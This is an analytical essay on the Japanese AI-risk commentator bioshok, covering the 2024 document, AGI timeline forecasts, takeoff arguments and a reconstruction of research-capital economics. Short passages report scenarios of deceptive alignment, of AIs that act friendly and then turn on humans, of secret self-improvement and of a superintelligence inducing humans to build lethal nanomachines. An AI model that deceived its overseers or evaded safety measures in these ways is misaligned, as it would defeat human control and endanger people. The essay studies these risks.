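# bioshok's commentary on frontier AI labs, model releases and capability progress

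## Who bioshok is and what can be read of the commentary

bioshok is a pseudonymous commentator who writes in Japanese about artificial intelligence and the harm that very capable AI systems might do. The main outlet is an account on X, @bioshok3. On LessWrong, an English-language forum with a long history of argument about AI risk, bioshok has a one-line profile that mentions regular tweets in Japanese on "AI alignment and the long-term risks of AGI". Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost every cognitive task a human can do. Part of the commentary concerns the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

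bioshok has a large audience for such a subject. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* (2025), which announced a July 2025 panel in Tokyo that bioshok joined, gave the account's following as 28 thousand and credited bioshok with an article whose title means "I believe the world will become like science fiction in ten years". The panel grew out of a manifesto by Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, who holds that humanity's most promising future is to live in symbiosis with AIs. On 1 January 2026 Yamakawa launched a chapter for that idea within the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese association, and bioshok is on the council of the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter (2026). Most of the other councillors are listed with a university or a company, while bioshok's entry mentions only posting on X about AI risk. None of these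 public roles is at a lab, so the value of the commentary depends on its sources and how bioshok uses them.

Until recently, Japanese readers had few sources for following the argument about AI risk. In March 2023 a LessWrong user asked, in English and Japanese, *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan?* (2023). Nearly a year and a half later, the same user could name three new Japanese bodies in the field: the AI Governance Association, a government AI Safety Institute, and ALIGN. bioshok's longest readable work, *AIのもたらす深刻なリスクとその歴史的背景* ("The serious risks of AI and their historical background"), came out between those dates, on 30 January 2024. In it, bioshok3 (2024) wrote that almost nothing in Japanese covered the background of the AI-risk argument, its logic and the proposed remedies together. This is bioshok's own estimate, though the forum question is consistent with it.

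### The vocabulary

In the 2024 document, bioshok's rough test for AGI is whether the system could stand in for a scientist, a chief executive or a novelist. The document defines transformative AI by its consequences, as AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural revolution. A system that automated all of chemistry might meet the second definition but not the first, because it could transform the economy and still be unable to write a passable novel. bioshok nevertheless gives both terms the same gloss, and also treats the "high-level machine intelligence" of expert surveys as roughly AGI. This is convenient for a newcomer, but it means that forecasts presented side by side in the document are about slightly different things.

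A timeline is an estimate of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, usually given as a probability by a certain date, such as the "50% chance of AGI by 2028" that bioshok attributes to the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Many such estimates rely on the scaling law, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls predictably as model size, data and computing power grow. A lab can train a few small models, plot their errors and extend the curve to estimate the error of a model ten times larger before training it. The curve doesn't show which new abilities the larger model will have. According to bioshok, researchers had known of the scaling law since about 2017, but the jump in language models' abilities in early 2022 still surprised many of them.

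The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. bioshok compares it to the AI that beat the top human Go players with strategies nobody had thought of, and worries that a much more capable AI might get round safety measures in the same way. Takeoff means the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, or the time it takes. Governments would have almost no time to respond to a takeoff of a few months, but far more if it took thirty years. bioshok's example of failed alignment is an AI that is told to eradicate cancer and might do so by killing the people who get it.

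### The 2024 document

bioshok's 154-page document opens with the events of 2023: the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the statement that put extinction risk from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed that AI poses serious risks. "Generative AI" had just been a buzzword of the year in Japan, and bioshok expected many readers to see the talk of extinction as a passing mood that came with the buzzword. bioshok answers that alignment research went back more than twenty years and had its roots in the transhumanist circles of the 1990s, which hoped to use technology to go beyond human limits.

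bioshok also had in mind readers who had met the word "alignment" through OpenAI's 2022 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of fine-tuning a language model on people's ratings of its answers. Such readers might think that alignment means keeping chatbots from biased or unfair remarks. bioshok allows that this can be part of it, but says the field came out of a different question, how to handle a superintelligence safely. For anyone persuaded enough to want to work on that, the last pages list courses, books and career advice.

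According to the table of contents, four subjects take up more than twenty pages each: how an AI could come to have the wrong goals, the history of the worry, alignment research, and governance. The history includes short biographies of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer whom bioshok credits with starting the field. The labs get only about four pages, on how effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, influenced OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Elsewhere they appear mostly as evidence for other points, especially in the opening chapter on how fast AI is moving. So the document mostly gives background for commentary on the labs, by explaining why bioshok thinks a new model or a shortened forecast matters.

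That frame depends less on short timelines than one might expect. bioshok stresses that not all experts accept that AI could threaten humanity's survival in the near future. The case for acting now is that technical and political problems can take decades to solve, so it makes sense to begin even if every lab leader's forecast turns out too early, advanced AI is decades away, and the chance of catastrophe is not large.

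The afterword partly repeats the summary at the front. In both, bioshok compares humanity's position to a race through a minefield and argues that the usual approach to new technology, releasing it first and fixing problems later, may fail with advanced AI. Seat belts came 43 years after the Model T, and lead stayed in petrol for decades, but societies kept the ability to correct those mistakes. An early failure to control a very capable AI could take that ability away.

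Other parts of the afterword are new and more speculative. bioshok does not know whether alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine, harder than the Apollo programme, or in some sense impossible. bioshok also argues that good behaviour would not show that an AI is aligned, since an AI has reason to act friendly either way. In a scenario bioshok borrows from Bostrom, systems seem to grow safer as they grow more capable, people relax, and then, in a prosperous world where nothing has gone wrong, the systems turn on them. This reasoning makes a lab's clean record with released models weak evidence of safety. It also raises the question of what observation would count in favour of safety, and bioshok names none in the afterword.

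The afterword also has a scenario about open-source models, which anyone can download and run. bioshok supposes that the most advanced systems at first stay closed for safety, isolated physically and from outside information, with limits on how far they may improve themselves. Then new chips or designs make large computing clusters unnecessary, and open models that improve themselves in secret and without limits overtake the closed ones. Catastrophe follows, with or without human misuse. The scenario depends on the conjecture that the restrictions slow the closed systems more than poor hardware slows the open ones. bioshok then asks, without recommending either measure, whether such a world would bring demands for monitoring devices on every person and much stronger police powers. bioshok says that such extremes do not necessarily follow from concern about the long-term future, and points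 to an essay that disputes the evidence that open models make bioterrorism more likely.

Twelve questions and answers follow, most of them objections that a sceptical newcomer might raise. One questioner asks whether a superintelligence would be clever enough to understand what we meant. bioshok replies that it would, but that it might still want something else, just as people who learn that their taste for artificial flavours evolved because it once led humans to nourishing food don't start craving nourishing food. This reply rests on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence and its goals are logically independent. Another questioner proposes building only narrow tools, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, instead of systems that act on their own. bioshok doubts that anyone can draw the line cleanly, expects demand for systems that plan and act to prevail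 anyway, and thinks somebody careless might build one even under a worldwide ban.

bioshok partly concedes one objection, that a superintelligence would have to wait for physical experiments like everybody else. bioshok grants that experiments might limit how fast it could develop technology, but lists reasons the limit might be looser than it looks: simulation can often replace an experiment, many experiments can run at once, and a better theorist needs fewer of them. bioshok later returned to this doubt, with numbers, in a comment on the *AI 2027* scenario. Many of the answers link to Stampy, an English-language collection of questions and answers on AI safety. The section is best read as a Japanese digest, chosen and arranged by bioshok, of replies that were already common in English.

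### The posts and the rest of the record

The document cites the X account in its passage on how far expectations of AGI have moved. For most of the figures there, bioshok links to the original source, such as the forecasting site Metaculus or the analyst Ajeya Cotra's own account of a changed estimate. For three people the links go to bioshok's own posts: Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Legg. X post numbers encode the time of posting, and these give one date in March 2023 and two in October 2023. bioshok seems to have used the account as a running file of what prominent people in AI had said, and to have drawn on it when writing at length. This is convenient, but anyone checking Altman's forecast arrives first at bioshok's report of it and has to go on from there to Altman's words.

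A post from late 2022 shows how much can get lost on that route. A Japanese notes page, *汎用人工知能* ("Artificial general intelligence"), reproduces it in full. In the post, bioshok passed on a text in which eight DeepMind researchers gave their opinions on a list of arguments that AGI would end in ruin. As the post describes it, one argument includes a story in which a superintelligence gets humans to make a certain DNA sequence, and timed nanomachines that grow from it kill everyone in the world within seconds. bioshok found it alarming that all eight more or less agreed. But the summary of that argument, which the notes page also quotes, is much more general. According to the summary, a sufficiently capable system with a moderate channel of influence on the world would have no difficulty reaching overwhelming power without human infrastructure. It doesn't mention nanomachines, which the keeper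 of the page guesses came from an essay by Yudkowsky. Someone could accept the general claim and still find the story far-fetched, but a reader who had only the post could easily believe that all eight researchers had endorsed the story.

bioshok's English comments on LessWrong are mostly questions. One asks where the term "AI alignment" came from, a matter to which the 2024 document gives a short section. Another concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while holding a different goal. bioshok3 wants to know whether that goal would bear some recognisable relation to what the model was trained on, or whether it could be something wholly unrelated, such as mass-producing objects of a peculiar shape. The comment on *AI 2027* is the longest, and the only one that contains a calculation. Since that scenario appeared in April 2025, the comment is later than that.

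A fair amount of bioshok's commentary is available for the period up to January 2024. The 2024 document covers the 2022 releases that bioshok regards as the start of the acceleration, including Google's language model PaLM and DeepMind's general-purpose agent Gato, and continues through ChatGPT and GPT-4. Much less is available after that. No readable post or article by bioshok has surfaced outside X on OpenAI's o1 of September 2024, which used extra computing time to reason before it answered, on GPT-5 of August 2025, or on any model released in 2026.

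The material from the later years is mostly about other topics. Another notes page, *技術未来予想* ("Predictions of future technology"), links to a blog by bioshok and to a YouTube talk on Yamakawa's manifesto. *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's account of the 2025 panel it organised, paraphrases a few of bioshok's remarks on public attitudes to living with AI. Readers can therefore check bioshok's earlier writing against the launches of 2024 to 2026, but they cannot tell what bioshok thought of those launches at the time.

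## Model releases and lab leaders' forecasts as evidence that AGI is near

In the opening chapter of the 2024 document, bioshok argues that AI has advanced faster than almost everyone expected, including AI researchers. bioshok dates the acceleration to 2022, some months before ChatGPT. That spring, Google announced PaLM, OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2, and DeepMind announced Gato, a single model that could chat, caption pictures and move a robot arm. Language models also became much better at some problems when people changed only the prompt. bioshok links to a January 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The same model could then solve word problems it had been failing, with no further training. Researchers already knew the scaling law, but it had not predicted such gains.

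bioshok uses the 2022 jump to dispute a popular explanation of ChatGPT's impact, that AI had been improving impressively for years and a convenient chat window finally let the public notice. bioshok3 calls this right in one respect but not quite accurate, because the jump also surprised machine-learning researchers and participants in prediction markets. GPT-4 then surprised even people who had worried about AI for years.

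The dates of the forecasts give this claim mixed support. In August 2022, Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, moved a personal estimate for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. ChatGPT came out three months later, so its interface cannot explain the change. But a survey of published AI researchers that ran from June to August 2022, after PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato, still found a median date of about 2060 for human-level AI, almost the same as a survey in 2016. The median moved to 2047 only in October 2023, when researchers had seen both ChatGPT and GPT-4. The interface need not be the reason for that shift, because GPT-4 was also a much better model. Still, the early-2022 jump seems to have impressed regular AI forecasters far more than it impressed the average researcher.

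### The forecasts and their sources

The document lists six forecasts to show how far expectations had moved by January 2024.

| Forecaster | Earlier estimate | Estimate in the 2024 document |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, median for AGI | 2050s (around 2021) | 2031 |
| Surveyed AI researchers, 50% chance of human-level AI | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| Ajeya Cotra, median for transformative AI | about 2050 (2020) | 2040 (2022) |
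| Geoffrey Hinton, AGI | 20 to 50 years away | 5 to 20 years away |
| Sam Altman, AGI or superintelligence | none | by 2031, no probability |
| Shane Legg, AGI | none | 50% by 2028 |

The survey figures are correct. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by human staff, gives the same shift from 2060 to 2047. It also includes a result from the same survey that bioshok's passage leaves out. The researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Deployment may explain some of that 69-year gap, but its size suggests that many respondents had no settled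 date in mind.

Sarma and colleagues also confirm Cotra's date of 2050. They report a Metaculus median of about 2070 in 2020, which is compatible with bioshok's "2050s" a year later if the median was already falling fast. They warn that Metaculus needs checkable criteria, which set a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do and probably make its dates earlier.

For the other three, the document cites bioshok's own posts. Hinton did give the range of 5 to 20 years, on X in May 2023, but added that it came without much confidence, which the document omits. Legg's figure fits the argument poorly, because Legg had already given 2028 as the mean of an estimate on a personal blog at the end of 2011, so GPT-4 did not bring the date forward. If anything, the other forecasters have been moving towards a date Legg chose before most of the deep-learning boom.

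### Why a small probability would be enough

bioshok does not rest the case for action on these six forecasts alone. The document also reports a 2023 review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in machine learning, which divided existing estimates by method. A model-based estimate comes from an explicit calculation. An analyst might guess how much computing power it takes to match a human brain, project how quickly that power is getting cheaper, and find the year in which somebody could afford it. A judgement-based estimate is what a person or group believes without such a model. Combined, the model-based estimates gave an 8% chance of AGI or transformative AI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2089. The judgement-based ones gave 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2045.

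bioshok describes both the 8% and the 25% as large. The reason is again that some mistakes allow no correction. Just before the review, the document quotes a 2002 paper in which Bostrom concludes that people have to foresee such dangers and pay for prevention in advance. If the remedies may also take decades to work out, as bioshok thinks, an 8% chance of AGI within six years is already uncomfortable.

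The document's figures allow a rough estimate of the extinction risk from AGI that arrives by 2030, though bioshok does not make one. The median respondent to the 2023 survey put the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction at 5 to 10%. Multiplying that by the 8% chance of AGI by 2030 gives a risk between one in 250 and one in 125. The estimate is crude because the two figures come from different people with different systems in mind. Still, even an 8% chance matters unless one thinks the danger is much smaller than the surveyed researchers do.

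Sarma and colleagues reach a similar position by analogy with defence planning, where governments prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. The argument does not require AGI to be near, so it makes little use of the model releases. If a probability of 8% is enough to justify starting, then starting was justified before GPT-4. The releases matter for deciding how much to spend and how quickly, which depends heavily on whether AGI is five or fifty years away.

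### Whether the forecasters are worth listening to

Altman and Legg work for companies that raise money and recruit staff on the promise of AGI, so short timelines are useful to them. They also see new models before outsiders do. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far their forecasts reflect this early access and how far they reflect their companies' interests, which is a good reason not to treat their dates as ordinary expert testimony.

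The other forecasts may be less independent than they look in a list. bioshok writes that the effective altruism community produced most of the early work on timelines, and Cotra worked for the largest foundation in that community. Metaculus users can read Cotra's reports, and Epoch's review collected estimates from people who read one another. If three forecasts move together, the same argument could have persuaded all three groups. But copying can't be the only influence, since Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often disagree sharply about timelines. The large surveys probably come closest to an independent check, and they gave the latest of the six dates.

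Surveys may also be unreliable, because past forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked, according to a small set of historical predictions that Sarma and colleagues cite. The 2047 date fits that pattern, since it was 24 years away in 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates and none seemed especially reliable. It concludes that the forecasts neither establish nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon. That uncertainty is enough to support bioshok's case for preparation, but it doesn't justify a confident date.

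### The sceptics' case and the reply

Some of the most serious sceptics no longer say that AI is overhyped. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they dispute that these improvements will transform society within a few years.

Most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, and progress on those tasks has been rapid. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between them and open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. A plausible reason for the gap is the way developers train reasoning models. They give the models problems with known answers, let them write long chains of reasoning, and reinforce the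 chains that end correctly. This works well for mathematics and code, but it is much harder to apply to choosing a research question, which has no known correct answer.

The rest of the case is about institutions. Even if AI designs drugs much faster, new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity, which took two to four decades to raise productivity in American factories after they first adopted it. These delays are a strong objection to expecting a century of progress in ten years, but a weaker one to bioshok's view, since a system could replace a scientist or a chief executive while its drugs were still in trials. The main worry in the 2024 document is loss of control, which could happen before hospitals and factories reorganise.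 So the chasm is the part of the case that bears on whether AGI is near.

Benjamin Todd argued in a March 2025 article for 80,000 Hours that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews forecasts from that period and concludes that most people underestimated progress over the following 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models reached 94% in September 2026. Lab leaders slightly overestimated the pace of progress, as what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

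AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favorable to the forecasters. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and marked four as missed, including forecasts by Altman, Hinton and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Five is a tiny sample, and the site selects the most prominent predictions and names no author. Hit-or-miss scoring also treats a forecast that comes true a few months late the same as one that never does, and Todd found that lab leaders' forecasts were mostly late.

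Todd's evidence does not close the chasm, because most of the forecasts concern benchmarks with checkable answers. Revenue is an exception. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Customers evidently value the products, but people also pay for many tools that could not replace a scientist.

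Results in mathematics narrow the disagreement further. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a 2024 survey whose median respondent, according to Todd, expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty around 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had thought AI might take much longer to produce new insights than to solve hard problems with known answers, and had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Novelty therefore seems to be less of a barrier than many people supposed. The sceptics can still keep their claim about open-ended work, because a proof is either right or wrong and a choice of research question is not.

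### What the later models have shown

Reasoning models are trained to use the chain-of-thought technique that had impressed bioshok in 2022. The most striking early result came in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 was tested on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that involve working out, from a few examples, the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. François Chollet, the test's creator, reported that o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power, while the earlier GPT-4o had scored 5%. He considered this a real advance but did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. The result fits bioshok's account of 2022 well, since it was another jump that surprised specialists, and it came on a test meant to resist memorisation. It also shows that a model can improve enormously on a test of general reasoning and still be far from general.

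Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster post-2024 progress would last or fall back to the older trend, but it continued after o3. He had predicted that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast of experts and superforecasters, but models reached 53% a year earlier. People used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% that most forecasters had expected, but Todd sees no large effect yet on employment or economic output.

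Expert reviewers nevertheless rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote for Kapoor and colleagues. The rejections count against treating a record benchmark score as a sign that AGI has arrived, but they are little help in predicting how long the weakness will last. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve.

Forecasts have moved in both directions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median was about 2033 in early 2026, slightly later than the 2031 bioshok reported two years earlier. They also cite calculations that update models like Cotra's with newer data and give central estimates around 2030. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported slightly shorter timelines in August 2026 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some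 experts thought superintelligence might arrive the following year.

The newest expert panel is far more cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplied together, these answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, whereas the judgement-based forecasts in Epoch's 2023 review gave a 25% chance by 2030. But the panel used a strict definition, under which the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human.

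The same experts also forecast how long a software task AI models would be able to complete by the end of 2026. The research organisation METR measures this as the longest task, by the time a human expert needs, that a model completes with 80% success. The panel's median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Since a model had nearly reached the year-end forecast by May, the panel's AGI forecasts may well be too late too. It is hard to say how much too late because, as Lifland and colleagues point out, nobody knows what task length would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite length would.

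## How fast AGI would lead to superintelligence and new technology

In the 2024 document, bioshok3 argues that takeoff might last only a few years. The argument comes largely from Bostrom, who even considers a takeoff that lasts minutes. A company can't give a person ten times the memory, but it could buy more memory and faster chips for a human-level AI, and so push it well past human ability without improving the algorithm. Progress might be faster still if the AI could also improve its own design and use each improvement to find the next.

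bioshok adds a forecast from Metaculus, where the median gap between AGI and superintelligence was about ten months at the end of 2023. The linked question concerns a slightly different gap, from "weak AGI" to an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions. Weak AGI is easier to build than the AGI of the document, which lengthens the gap. An oracle is probably easier than a superintelligence that acts in the world, which shortens it. So the ten months are a rough guide at best to the takeoff bioshok has in mind.

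### Copies and speed

The document's most concrete picture of takeoff comes from an essay by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt about "GPT-2030", a hypothetical language model from 2030. Steinhardt estimates that the model's developer could run 1.8 million agents at once, each working at five times human speed. If the developer paid five times as much for each operation, each agent could work at 125 times human speed and finish a year of human work in three days. The same budget would then cover only about 14,000 agents.

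The two versions are consistent, since the faster agents have five times the price and would do roughly a fifth of the work. In a calendar year, they would do 1.75 million years of human work, compared with about 9 million for the slower ones. The developer might still prefer the faster agents, because a researcher often needs one result before attempting the next. bioshok notes that the United States has only about 3,000 mathematicians, so GPT-2030 might match the yearly output of all mathematicians every few days.

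Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many lesser minds that far outperforms any existing company or state. A speed superintelligence thinks like a person, but much faster. bioshok concludes that one or the other could come early even if no single copy of the AI were smarter than a human.

This conclusion assumes that research output grows in proportion to years of work, but copies of one model may well work on the same ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, assumes that a hundred times as many researchers would make research only about 30 times faster. Waiting for experiments could also slow research. An agent working at 125 times human speed could do four months' thinking during a one-day experiment, so in laboratory science it might spend most of its time waiting.

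### AI research done by AI

Takeoff depends above all on AI research, where most experiments run on computers. According to a report cited in the document, progress speeds up considerably once AI can automate about 20% of cognitive tasks. If so, the acceleration would begin well before AGI.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. The 26% is a share of the work at one company, so it can't be compared directly with the 20%, which is a share of all cognitive tasks. It also doesn't measure how much faster the research went. Still, such a steep rise within six months fits a takeoff of years better than one of decades.

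AI research can keep accelerating on the same chips only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. Otherwise, the first generation of AI researchers brings a burst of progress and the next brings a smaller one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance that the acceleration would sustain itself at about 50%.

Part of the disagreement is about chips. According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, about half of AI progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, so a tenfold improvement in algorithms would make AI about five times better on the same chips. Sceptics answer that researchers need chips to find out which algorithms work. Reed (2026) also argues, in *The Goodhart Singularity*, that automating AI research would not be sufficient for superintelligence. Anthropic's figure can't settle this, because it doesn't separate work with checkable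 answers from open-ended work, at which AI has been weaker.

### How much equipment new technology would need

Even a superintelligence would need people or robots to build and test its inventions. bioshok, posting as bioshok3, raised this on LessWrong with an *AI 2027* author, apparently in a comment on another of that author's essays. No reply has surfaced. *AI 2027* depicts AI achieving several centuries' worth of technological progress within one or two years. bioshok accepts that an intelligence explosion is possible and does not doubt that superintelligence could speed up technology enormously. But bioshok asks how far research capital, such as laboratories, instruments and pilot plants, would have to grow first, since the technology in *AI 2027* seems to arrive without a very large expansion of industry.

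For numbers, bioshok turns to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In that paper's model, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 620-fold, and ten-million-fold growth gives more than 300 years of progress. Footnote 68 brings in equipment with a production function, a formula for how much research a given mix of inputs yields:

output = K^0.3 × C^0.7

K is research capital, C is cognitive effort, and both start at 1. The 0.7 comes from National Science Foundation data in which labour makes up about 70% of research spending. bioshok describes the footnote correctly. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. Its elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 1, so enough cognitive effort can make up for any shortage of capital. If C grows by a factor of 10^10, output grows by a factor of 10^7 with no new capital,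 which is enough for 300 years. bioshok says this case needs about three times the capital, slightly more than necessary by this arithmetic.

bioshok then replaces Cobb-Douglas with a more general function that allows other values of σ. The comment gives the results but not the formula. A reconstruction from the standard form is:

output = [0.3K^ρ + 0.7C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so C^ρ shrinks as C grows. With unlimited thinking, that term falls to zero, and output cannot rise above 0.3^(1/ρ) times K. At σ = 0.75, ρ is −1/3 and the ceiling is 0.3^(−3), or about 37 times the starting output. At σ = 0.7, it is about 17 times. For example, a million more theorists cannot get many more observations out of a telescope that astronomers already use every night.

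Output can exceed the ceiling only if K grows. A century of progress in a decade takes 620 times the output, so K must grow by a factor of 620/37, or about 17, which matches the increase in capital that bioshok reports. The table compares bioshok's figures with the reconstruction, holding C at 10^10.

| σ | Ceiling with fixed capital | Capital for 100 years: bioshok | Capital for 100 years: reconstruction | Capital for 300 years: bioshok | Capital for 300 years: reconstruction |
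|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | not given | no increase | about 3 times | no increase |
| 0.8 | 123 times | not given | 5 times | not given | 140,000 times |
| 0.75 | 37 times | 17 times | 17 times | several hundred thousand times | 340,000 times |
| 0.7 | 17 times | 45 times | 37 times | 650,000 times | 660,000 times |

The match is close except for the 45. bioshok says the capital for 300 years of progress at σ = 0.75 equals hundreds of times current world GDP, and calls the assumption that σ is 1 decisive. bioshok suggests that if σ is really 0.75, one or two years might bring only about a century of progress. That could still cure most diseases, slow ageing substantially and put robots everywhere, but it might not reach mind uploading or atomically precise manufacturing, both of which appear in *AI 2027*.

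How much σ matters depends on C. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two values of C for its conservative case, 10^7 in a table and 10^10 in the text, and bioshok's calculation uses the larger. At σ = 0.75 the choice hardly matters, because a thousand times more thinking adds about 3% to output when capital is fixed. But at σ = 1, if thinking grows only 10^7-fold, capital must also grow 10^7-fold to give 300 years. So for 300 years, bioshok's contrast between three times the capital and several hundred thousand times holds only with the larger C. A century needs no new capital at σ = 1 with either value.

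bioshok also seems too generous to *AI 2027* about the period. The 620-fold requirement, from which bioshok's figure of 17 appears to come, is for a century of progress in ten years. Fitting that progress into two years means going five times faster, which takes about 8.5 times the research effort once duplicated work is counted. At σ = 0.75, capital would have to grow about 145 times within two years.

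### Whether the historical estimate applies to superintelligence

bioshok's range for σ comes from Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, and the citation is accurate. They constructed a measure of the research capital stock in the United States and estimated how it combined with research labour to produce patent applications between 1968 and 2019. Their σ was 0.7 to 0.8. They conclude that ideas have not become harder to find, but that the capital needed to find them has become scarce.

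Extending this to superintelligence is a large step, because nothing in those fifty years resembled a ten-billion-fold rise in thinking with equipment held fixed, and the ceiling exists only if σ stays the same throughout such a rise. The formula also gives a strange result when equipment grows and the number of researchers stays fixed. At σ = 0.75, even unlimited equipment would raise their output less than threefold. If that had held since the seventeenth century, all the telescopes, microscopes and computers since then could not have made a fixed group of scientists three times as productive. A defender of the formula can answer that scientists' methods improved too, which counts as more research labour. Growiec and colleagues do find that the productivity of research labour rose by about 1% a year, but at that rate it less than doubled over their whole period.

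So a constant σ is hard to believe over such a wide range, but that doesn't mean the true value is near 1. In most of the historical cases, equipment grew faster than the workforce. AI would do the reverse by increasing the amount of thinking faster than the amount of equipment, and there is no good precedent for that. Research labour also normally includes technicians who set up and run experiments, and AI can't replace their manual work without robots. A laboratory can also adapt to a new balance of inputs much more easily over ten years than over one, so the right σ for a scenario as fast as *AI 2027* could be lower than the historical estimate.

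### Simulation, better experiments and new capital

bioshok's last question is whether a superintelligence could itself raise σ towards 1, by simulating experiments or by getting more information from the same apparatus. The two have different effects in the formula. Better use of apparatus acts like extra capital and leaves σ alone: if every experiment yields twice as much information, the ceiling doubles. Apparatus that became 17 times as informative would therefore do as well as 17 times as much apparatus.

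Simulation raises σ because it lets thinking replace laboratory work, and even a modest rise would have a large effect. In the reconstruction, a σ of about 0.85 is enough for a century of progress in a decade with no new capital, while three centuries would require a σ of 1. bioshok's case is therefore much stronger against the "several centuries" of *AI 2027* than against one century of progress in a decade.

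*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is optimistic about both routes. It expects simulation to replace many experiments in fields such as biochemistry and materials science. Where experiments remain necessary, AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour designing the most useful ones. The paper's best example is AlphaFold, whose 200 million predicted protein structures would in some respects have taken millions of researcher-years to determine by experiment. However, AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, and where no such data exist, somebody has to collect them first.

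The paper also notes that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug trials take as long as they do now. OpenAI's solution to the fluid-flow problem, for example, needed no laboratory. This is a fair answer to a question about average progress, but bioshok also asks about particular technologies, and a century's worth of mathematics would not by itself stop ageing.

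The other way past the ceiling is to build equipment quickly. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* predicts that physical industry will take off later than AI and grow more slowly, partly because robots improve more slowly than chips and algorithms. But it suggests that human workers directed by AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before fully automatic factories take over. Research capital might grow faster than total output, since it is a small part of the economy and companies would have good reason to favour it. Seventeenfold growth over a decade then looks quite possible, but 145-fold growth in two years does not. The economists Trammell and Korinek write that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself.

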